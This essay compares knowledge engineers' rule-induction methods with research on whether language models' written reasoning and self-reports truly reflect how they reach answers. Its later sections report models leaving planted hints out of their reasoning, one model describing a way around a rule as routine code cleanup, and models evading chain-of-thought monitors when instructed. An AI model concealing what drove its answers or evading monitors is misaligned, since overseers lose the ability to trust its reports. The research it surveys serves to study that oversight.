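The study compared two ways to build a program quickly and was reasonable for that purpose, but it was a poor test of how well pathologists know their own reasoning, because so much of what went into the rules attributed to them came from other people.

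In Ben-David and Mandel's own, simpler experiment, students graded about a hundred imaginary lecturers, each described by four qualities such as teaching method and attitude to students. The students then wrote rules to match their grades. Only 14 completed both parts satisfactorily. For each student, the researchers trained several models on 70% of the grades and used the models and the student's rules to predict the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average squared error was 0.32 for neural networks, 0.53 for ordinary regression and 1.27 for the students' rules. The neural network predicted the grades more accurately than the student's own rules in all 14 cases.

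The students' rules did even worse than these comparisons suggest. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always predicting the average grade would have given a squared error of about 0.98. The students probably knew more about how they had just graded than their rules showed. Each student wrote about 13 rules to cover 625 possible lecturers, and the rules may have fitted together badly or left gaps that a conversation would have filled. Ben-David and Mandel acknowledge that their subjects weren't experts and that the rules were first drafts, which an engineer would have revised.

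### Transformers and thunderstorms

Michie describes two systems that were used outside the laboratory. One, EARL, diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers from the gases dissolved in their cooling fluid. Repairing or replacing a transformer cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. The Hartford Steam Boiler insurance company installed EARL, and in all 30 test cases the program gave the same diagnosis as the expert whose knowledge it was based on. This is good evidence that the method could work, though a program that disagreed with him in 5% of cases would still have about a one in five chance of matching him on all 30.

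WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its builders used about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations. Michie says it compared favourably with the national forecasting centre on some test cases, but he gives no figures.

Quinlan mentions a bigger commercial success, at Westinghouse, which credited an induction program with raising its revenue from a nuclear fuel process by more than ten million dollars a year. His source is a letter quoted in a trade journal. Michie was a director of Intelligent Terminals, a company that sold induction software, including the tool behind WILLARD. These reports show that companies used rule induction, but independent evidence of how well it worked is scarce.

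### What the expert still has to supply

In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, published in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Bloomfield questioned whether the method avoided the problem with interviews. He asked why experts who can't fully explain their decisions should be any better at choosing examples. Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction* that this ability was "a regular empirical finding" and cited the soybean study. But that study used hundreds of diagnosed plants, so it is weak evidence on whether experts can think up a small set of examples that covers their skill. WILLARD's 140 examples are closer to such a test.

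Before anyone can collect examples, the expert has to name the attributes. Michie knew of no other source for them, but he thought experts could name them easily. He thought their main mistake was naming too many, and the algorithm could discard the extras. This seems too optimistic. If the valve operator has never noticed that he listens to the pump, nobody will record its sound, and the algorithm will fit his decisions to whatever readings were recorded. The engineer may still get a warning, as with fills 4 and 5. Bratko and Michie also say that induction helps experts see where an attribute is missing.

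Sometimes the expert has to supply a relationship as well as the separate readings. Bloomfield tested whether a commercial program related to ID3 could learn which points on a graph lay on the line *y* = *x*. The program could only compare *x* or *y* with fixed numbers, so it divided the graph into rectangles and never found the rule. Bratko and Michie replied that it would have succeeded if someone had given it the attribute "*x* equals *y*". They are right, but anyone who knows to add that attribute has already solved the problem. Similarly, an operator who shuts the feed when inflow exceeds outflow would have to tell the engineer that the comparison matters, or the program would produce a long list of thresholds.

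The rules also depend on which cases they are learned from. A plant's records accurately represent ordinary fills but may contain no pump failures. The operator can make up rare cases, but he will probably base them on his own ideas about what matters. If he believes that the level decides everything, he will vary the level and give little thought to the pump. His decisions about imaginary fills are also predictions of what he *would* do, and Ericsson and Simon thought people had to infer such predictions. His theory of his own work can therefore influence the rules even if he never states it.

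The labels can also contain errors, because an expert who is tired or distracted will misclassify some cases. The tree may then grow extra branches to account for these errors. Quinlan reduced this problem by making the program ignore a question unless its apparent relevance was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The labels can also come from actual outcomes instead of the expert's decisions. One of Michie's students built a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index, and could train it either on a professional forecaster's predictions or on what the index then did. The engineer could similarly label each fill by whether the tank overflowed. This might well produce a safer program than copying the operator, but the rules would describe how the tank behaves rather than how the operator makes decisions.

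### Trees that experts can't read

A decision tree can be accurate and still make no sense to an expert. Quinlan used ID3 on a chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight, to recognise positions where the knight's side would lose within three moves (counting both players' moves). The computer took 34 seconds to build a tree with 177 nodes from 715 cases. The tree ran five times as fast as the best conventional program Quinlan could write, which had taken him months. But when Michie's group showed the tree to a chess master, he could not understand it.

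An unreadable tree is a problem if people have to check the program. Michie was content to use one for some jobs, but not to control a nuclear power station. Quinlan thought the main obstacle to building large expert systems by induction was that experts could not recognise anything familiar in the trees.

Alen Shapiro, who worked on the problem at Edinburgh with Tim Niblett, offered a solution called structured induction. The expert first breaks the problem into smaller questions that mean something to him. For the tank, these might be "Is the pump failing?" and "Is the tank about to overflow?" The engineer collects examples for each question and induces a small tree from them. Another small tree combines the answers to determine whether to shut the feed. Quinlan reports that in one problem this turned a large and totally opaque tree into nine small ones, each of which made sense to an expert.

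Breaking the problem into pieces is a sensible compromise, and WILLARD consisted of thirty such pieces. But the expert can only break up the problem by explaining how he thinks about it, so the engineer is again relying on a verbal report. This report is more modest than before, since he has to name the questions but doesn't have to explain how he answers them.

Bloomfield pointed out that an expert may approve of the finished tree without reasoning that way. Jacobsen accepted the soybean rules because they were more accurate than the ones he had written, which is a good reason to use them but doesn't mean they describe his thinking.

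The engineer's eight fills show why decisions alone can't establish how an expert reasons. Her tree tests the pump first and the level second, but a tree that tested the level first would make the same decisions in every possible fill. ID3 put the pump first because it had the higher gain in her file, and a few more fills with high levels could have reversed the order without any change in how the operator works. He may always read the gauge first, or he may recall an earlier fill and use neither test. To find out, she needs evidence from the job, such as where he looks and what he says while the tank is filling.

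## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model's written reasoning often shows part of how it reached its answer, especially when the problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down. But it can leave out something that changed the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it much as a knowledge engineer reads a think-aloud protocol. Developers can test this reasoning more strictly than anyone could test the valve operator's, because they can run the same question a hundred times with the model keeping no memory of earlier attempts, change one sentence of the question, or rewrite the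 reasoning halfway through.

### One token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the question is 24 × 36 and the text so far ends with "24 × 6 =". The program running the model passes the question and the text so far through a series of calculations, called layers, and gets a probability for every token that could come next, which might be 97% for "144". The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. It might end up with "24 × 6 = 144, 24 × 30 = 720, so 864."

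This looks very like the protocol of a person multiplying aloud, with its intermediate results in the order they arose. But the operator can act on the thought "pump's rough" whether or not he voices it. The model's text goes back in as input, so "144" can be one of the causes of "864". In the usual design, a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token. (Later tokens can also draw on partial results that the layers computed for earlier ones, so the text isn't the model's only memory.)

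The text also leaves out most of the calculation. A model does billions of multiplications and additions to get from "24 × 6 =" to "144", but only the result appears. Something else in the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, may affect the calculation without being mentioned in the text. Ericsson and Simon thought that people couldn't report the steps by which they recognize something either.

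### Planting a hint

Researchers can apply the logic of the 1977 experiments to language models by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by biasing the questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the bias. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that if similar reasoning leads to different answers depending on the bias, the question must be affecting the answer by some route besides the written reasoning.

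The most cited figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions: an opinion about the answer, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual marker, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and an answer from "unauthorized access". Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

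A changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test used at OpenAI, another developer, which runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the model picks B, the hinted answer, in 6 runs without the hint and 24 with it. The hint then accounts for about 18 of the 24, and if only 9 chains of thought mention it, at least half of the affected runs left it out. Nisbett and Wilson used the same subtraction for "Tide". It estimates how many runs the hint changed but doesn't show which ones.

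Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size. Young also scored the same texts by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

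| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second from bottom in one column and top in the other, probably because a text can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent work. A word search counts that mention as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance may not. For hints of this kind, Young found agreement between scoring methods as low as 0.06, where 0 means chance agreement. Byrd's human coders reached 0.43 on their harder question.

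Differences between judges may also explain much of the disagreement about DeepSeek-R1, for which Young reported a faithfulness rate of 74.8%, almost twice Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, which could have raised the rate. But *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication, used Chen's wording and also found R1's reasoning much more faithful than Chen had. When an older model judged the same texts, the result came close to Chen's, so the reported rate depends partly on how strictly the judge reads.

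The replication covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. All of them changed some answers to match wrong hints, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models used such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for many of the newest models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the hint. An automated research program ran the experiments, and the person who designed them was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

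All thirty models mentioned correct hints less often than wrong ones. This is partly because a model that missed a question once may solve it on a second attempt without needing the hint. Even after the replication dropped questions that a model sometimes got right unaided, the median gap was 19 percentage points. A correct hint may be easier to leave out because the model can write a good argument for the same answer.

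### Rewriting the reasoning

To find out whether the written reasoning affected the answer, which a hint test can't show, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. If someone alters "144" to "154" in the multiplication and the model finishes with 874, its answer depended on that line.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and immediately asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options,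 and picked another wrong answer.

The middle columns below give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
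| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without the written reasoning, so the reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached that answer. On algebra questions, it clearly used what it had written. Oddly, on logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but rarely improved the score.

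Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model was using the extra tokens for calculations it didn't write down. The dots didn't improve its performance. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. These results come from one model from 2023.

If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its written reasoning, it may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake a sentence later. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with this by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it. But even when the answer clearly depends on the text, the text may not be a full account of how the model reached it. Similarly, a person who continues from altered notes is using them,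 but may still have left out why he began them as he did.

The two kinds of test can therefore give conflicting results for the same reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave hints to three small models, and in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it. Yet replacing that reasoning with three dots sometimes changed the answer again. Some of a hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to answer B. They argue that such reasoning is incomplete, and that researchers shouldn't call it unfaithful just because it omits the hint.

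This is a fair point about what the hint test measures. Ericsson and Simon also expected people's protocols to be incomplete, and still found them useful. But here the model's written reasoning leaves out the hint that changed its answer, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint will be misled about why the model chose B.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled each question repeatedly and found that, for one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the model had been short of space. But repeated sampling alone would give a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts a chance of 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A single chain of thought would still leave the professor out most of the time. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly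 raised the chance of a mention.

### Problems that need the page

Most of these hints were so easy to use that a model did not need to write about them. It could, for example, copy an answer from the metadata without any working. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that researchers should treat the written reasoning as a scratchpad and look at tasks where the model needs one. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

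Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR first measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything. METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues that required writing, in which the reasoning may have left out both the main steps and any mention of a clue.

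METR also had a model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether there had been one. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly ruled out 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well when the clue was trivial, perhaps because a correct answer with no proper derivation is suspicious. These rates are impressive, but a monitor usually looks for something rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 380 runs that hadn't used one.

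METR's result closely resembles Ericsson and Simon's claim that people can report information they attended to. But a model's text is better evidence than a person's speech in one respect. If a model can't get further without writing an intermediate result, that result has to be in the text in some form, whereas a person can hold a number in mind without saying it.

The agreement also has the same limit. METR counted reasoning as faithful in a "relaxed" sense if it showed the main steps, even if it gave a false account of where they came from. In METR's example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" falsely writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then correctly works out 23. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models did so unreliably, even on hard clues. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have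 made them mention the clues more often.

Guan and colleagues go further and argue that developers shouldn't aim for complete faithfulness. They care about monitorability, which is whether a reader can predict something about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. A model doing long multiplication may skip "2 × 2 = 4", but a reader who can multiply can still follow the working. But if the model leaves out a professor's opinion, the reader can't fill it in unless he has some reason to suspect there was one.

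### Rewarding the right words

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Training favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers if the grader scores only the answer, but it also favours reasoning that reads well if the grader scores the reasoning too.

If a grader subtracts a point whenever a model's written reasoning defers to a professor, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer relying on professors or by no longer mentioning them. The reasoning would look equally independent either way, so fewer mentions of professors wouldn't show that the model had stopped relying on them.

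Leaving a model's written reasoning ungraded during training doesn't guarantee that it will be faithful either. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the model for using the hints but gave no reward for mentioning them.

Guan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on its models' chains of thought. This has been difficult to do consistently. Redwood Research, an outside group, reported in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI had examined whether this damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

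### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything, a monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra mostly wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap was smaller for longer chains of thought.

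The gap between what influences a model's answer and what appears in its written reasoning did not close everywhere. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them independently of that opinion. This closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people in 1977. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Someone who wants to know what influenced a model should therefore read the answer as well as the reasoning.

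In some coding tasks, Astra's reasoning described a way around a rule as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's more plainly described it as bypassing the rule. OpenAI attributes part of the difference in scores to how the monitor distinguished suspicious text from innocent text. The monitor was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have interpreted text like its own more easily. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its new product, and empty reasoning is hard to attribute to the monitor.

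OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to do so.

OpenAI suggests that Astra has less *need* to put its reasoning into words. That would fit Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks studied. It also resembles Ericsson and Simon's view of how practice shortens experts' reports. OpenAI warned that if later models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

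A change in design could have the same effect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a "looped" design, which can send a calculation through the same layers several times before producing a token. The safety experts Fortune describes feared that other companies would copy the method and take it further, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. With more loops, a model could solve harder problems before it had to write anything, so METR's reassuring result would apply to fewer problems.

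## Can a language model report on processes it has not written down?

A language model can sometimes report correctly on a process it has not written down, but most of the evidence comes from cases where researchers had trained or planted what it had to report. When people ask how it ordinarily works, it may give a textbook explanation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It does two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answhas to be 95, because 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

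Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but developed its own internal method for doing it. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same of people's explanations.

### How to trace a sum

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom means much, so researchers train another network to pick out "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They use these features to build a replacement model that imitates the original, then draw a graph of which features contributed to the answer. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original.

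Researchers test the hypothesis by changing a feature and observing what the original model does, a test they could not run on the valve operator's thought about the pump. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin", and the graph shows a Texas feature as an intermediate step. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento".

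The method captures only a fraction of the calculation, even for a short question, so Claude might do some carrying that the researchers missed. But Claude's explanation would still leave out the two calculations they did find.

### Right by luck

Suppose another model does carry the 1, but reports this only because textbooks describe addition that way. Its report is true, but it would have given the same report even if it had added the numbers differently.

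Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes produced the report. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both. The second model's report is faithful but not grounded, which Nisbett and Wilson suspected was true of most of people's correct explanations. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare people's reports with observers' guesses, but researchers can look inside a model for a connection between the process and the report.

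### Macbeth buys a condo

To check whether a report is faithful, researchers need to know the right answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known preferences into two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by fine-tuning them on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was negative, he preferred lower ceilings.

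The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, as in policy capturing with people. They asked each model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute, so it couldn't look back at its own choices. It also couldn't use common sense to guess the weights, because they were random.

| Correlation with the weights shown in the trained model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
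|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers had intended | .84 | .87 |
| Weights the trained model reported | .54 | .50 |
| Weights the original model reported, before any of this training | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights the trained model reported after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model to give the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these new characters, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about .80.

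Part of the gain may come from learning to use the scale. A model might report a weight of 80 for price, meaning that price matters a lot, when its choices imply −80 because it tends to reject options with high prices. Practice would teach it to add the minus sign without teaching it anything about itself. Common sense could also guide both the choice and the report for the untrained preferences.

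Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models on the choices may also have taught them to state the right weights without introspecting.

### Reports that come later than the skill

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals anyone can examine. They trained adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model, and saved copies during training. In an early copy of the largest model, the choices already correlated .82 with the intended weights, but the model's reports correlated only .25 with the weights behind its choices. In a later copy, these correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

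Here, more training made the model's knowledge easier to report, whereas Anderson thought that practice makes people's knowledge harder to put into words. The result may be specific to Qwen3, since Gemma 4, a large model from another family, learned to report well without the same delay.

The researchers then removed groups of adapter layers to see which ones mattered, and found that the later copy depended on layers five or six places nearer the start of the network. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had not learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more faithful. This is fairly good evidence that it matters where a preference is stored, though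 it doesn't explain why longer training moved the preferences.

The researchers also devised a test for grounding that doesn't require reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported faithfully. The researchers scored every part of each new adapter separately for its contribution to the choices and to the reports. If the two sets of scores are similar, the model is probably using the same stored preference to choose and to report.

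The faithful models averaged .34 and the unfaithful ones .08 on a measure where 1 means that the two sets have the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. The scores overlapped a good deal. If they followed bell curves, a random faithful model would score higher than a random unfaithful one about 82% of the time, so the test can't establish that any one model is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which would be like the people Nisbett and Wilson describe whose reports are accurate only because their theories happen to be right.

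Another difficulty is that all the faithful models came from the later saved copy and all the unfaithful ones from the early copy. The test may partly be detecting which copy a model came from, and using 32 pairs doesn't rule this out because they all share the same two starting points.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can also temporarily change a model's internal state and ask whether it detects the change. For example, they record the model's activations when a prompt mentions bread and when it doesn't, and use the difference as a pattern for "bread". They then add this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes detect such an injection and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time, according to *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel,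 Vanek and colleagues, 2026).

If the injection continues while the model answers, the model may start writing about bread and infer from its own words that something is wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this by injecting the concept only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They stopped the injection before asking the question, so the model could detect it only from partial results stored earlier.

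When researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether it detected an injected thought, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Because the document had little effect without an injection, the model wasn't just following a hint to say yes.

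The injection might have made the model less certain in general. It hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but it made "yes" up to 25.8 percentage points more likely on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, these answers changed more than the answers about injected thoughts.

The researchers therefore gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. In the best of 24 versions of the prompt, an intermediate layer picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise couldn't produce these results. But Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) argue that such results show only that the injected pattern is still present, not that the model recognises it as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

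In their own experiments, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could detect that something was odd but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses at the concept tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, the fire lieutenant who credited extrasensory perception had sensed that something was wrong without knowing what.

According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models that noticed injections couldn't reliably tell them from comparable changes to the text they were reading. The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual, wherever it comes from.

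A model can also deny an injection that it has detected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated each layer's activations into the words they favoured, "yes" was strong a few layers before the end and then faded in the last two or three. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues suggest a possible reason: models detect injections largely because of the training that turns them into assistants, but this training also teaches them to refuse requests. When they suppressed the patterns behind refusal in one model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

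Developers could train models to report injected concepts more readily. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to do this even for concepts that were not injected during training, such as "volcano". Such training could produce a useful detector, but it doesn't show that the model could report its own states beforehand.

### Does a model have a short-term memory?

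Ericsson and Simon thought people could report what was in short-term memory, and some of these results from language models look similar. In the early copy of Qwen3, a preference could guide the model's choices even though the model apparently couldn't report it. In the injection experiments, a concept that appeared nowhere in the text remained available to the model when it was asked a later question.

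But the preferences are lasting changes to the model's weights, so they are more like long-term memory. An injected concept is closer to a passing thought, except that the results a model stores for earlier text don't fade within seconds the way a person's thoughts do. According to Ericsson and Simon, a person who still has "pump's rough" in mind can normally say so if he is willing. Qwen, however, usually output "no" while its own intermediate layers favoured "yes". Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will report a state just because the state is present and affecting its behaviour.

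### A reset button that did nothing

People often ask models how things are going. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 a secretly impossible task. The models had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state and relieving "processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

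After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect. Making the reply neutral changed little, so most of the effect seems to have come from the tool's description. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported relief, while Claude stopped using the tool.

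The ratings didn't measure progress on the task, because there was none, but they may not have been false. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can make a patient feel less pain, so the patient is telling the truth when he says it helped. The description may have changed something inside the models, which they then reported in their ratings. The experiment can't distinguish this from the models writing whatever fits the description. Either way, developers shouldn't use such ratings to judge whether a model is making progress.

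### Would another model know as much?

Researchers can repeat Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers by having one model predict another's behaviour.

Plunkett and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers and found that each model predicted its own answers better than other models could predict them. This suggests that a model has some private information about itself. But the model could work out its answer and then describe it, much as the operator could imagine the gauge at 75 percent and say what he would do. He could predict his decision correctly this way without knowing how he makes it.

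Song and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result when they asked models for judgments about language. According to Atkinson and colleagues, a model's advantage in describing itself was largely due to similarity between models. If a very similar model can predict a model's behaviour almost as well as the model itself can, the model doesn't need private access to predict itself. In a second paper, Song and colleagues argued that a report should count as introspection only if the model has such access, and that a causal link between the model's state and its report is not enough.

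This is a stricter standard than grounding. A model's report would be grounded if the model chose and reported from the same stored fact about Macbeth, but an outsider who had studied enough of its choices could still give the same weights. Whether a report meets the stricter standard hardly matters to someone who only wants correct weights, but it matters a great deal when a process leaves no trace in behaviour, because an outsider then has nothing to study.

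### Translating a state into English

Another approach is to have a second model describe what is going on inside the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text. One adapted copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a single set of activations *h* into a short English description. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for making the rebuilt version *ĥ* as close as possible to the original, by reducing the squared distance

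‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a state from and still be wrong about what the state does. Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need little more than the first half. If the second half is false, the score falls only to the extent that its wording changes the rebuilt activations. Similarly, if the valve operator writes "the 2:10 reading, when I panicked" in his log, a colleague can find the right reading whether or not the operator panicked.

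Johansson and colleagues could expose people's false explanations for choosing a face because they had their own record of the choice, and a comparable record is missing here. The verbalizer also differs from Ericsson and Simon's speakers, who reported what they attended to during a task. It is a separate copy of the model that interprets a stored state afterwards, so it is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, though it has far more information than they did.

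Šekrst and Geld want descriptions to separate what identifies a state from what the state supposedly does, and want researchers to test the claims about what it does by changing the state. The developers already do some of this. When Claude was about to write a rhyming line, the verbalizer's description mentioned "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference to steer Claude, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. They also acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details, and found that these did not become rarer with training.

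Such a test is hardest to design for the claims people most want to check, such as the verbalizer's output that a model believes it is being tested. Researchers can confirm that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary conversations. But that state might be a response to the artificial style of the test questions, and the model might have no belief about being tested.

### Why one success doesn't vouch for the rest

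Researchers can test a language model's reports about itself in ways that Nisbett and Wilson could not test people's. They can give a model randomly chosen preferences, keep a copy of the model from before it had them, and question the model in a conversation where it has made no choices. They can also switch off part of the network to see whether the model's choice and its report change together.

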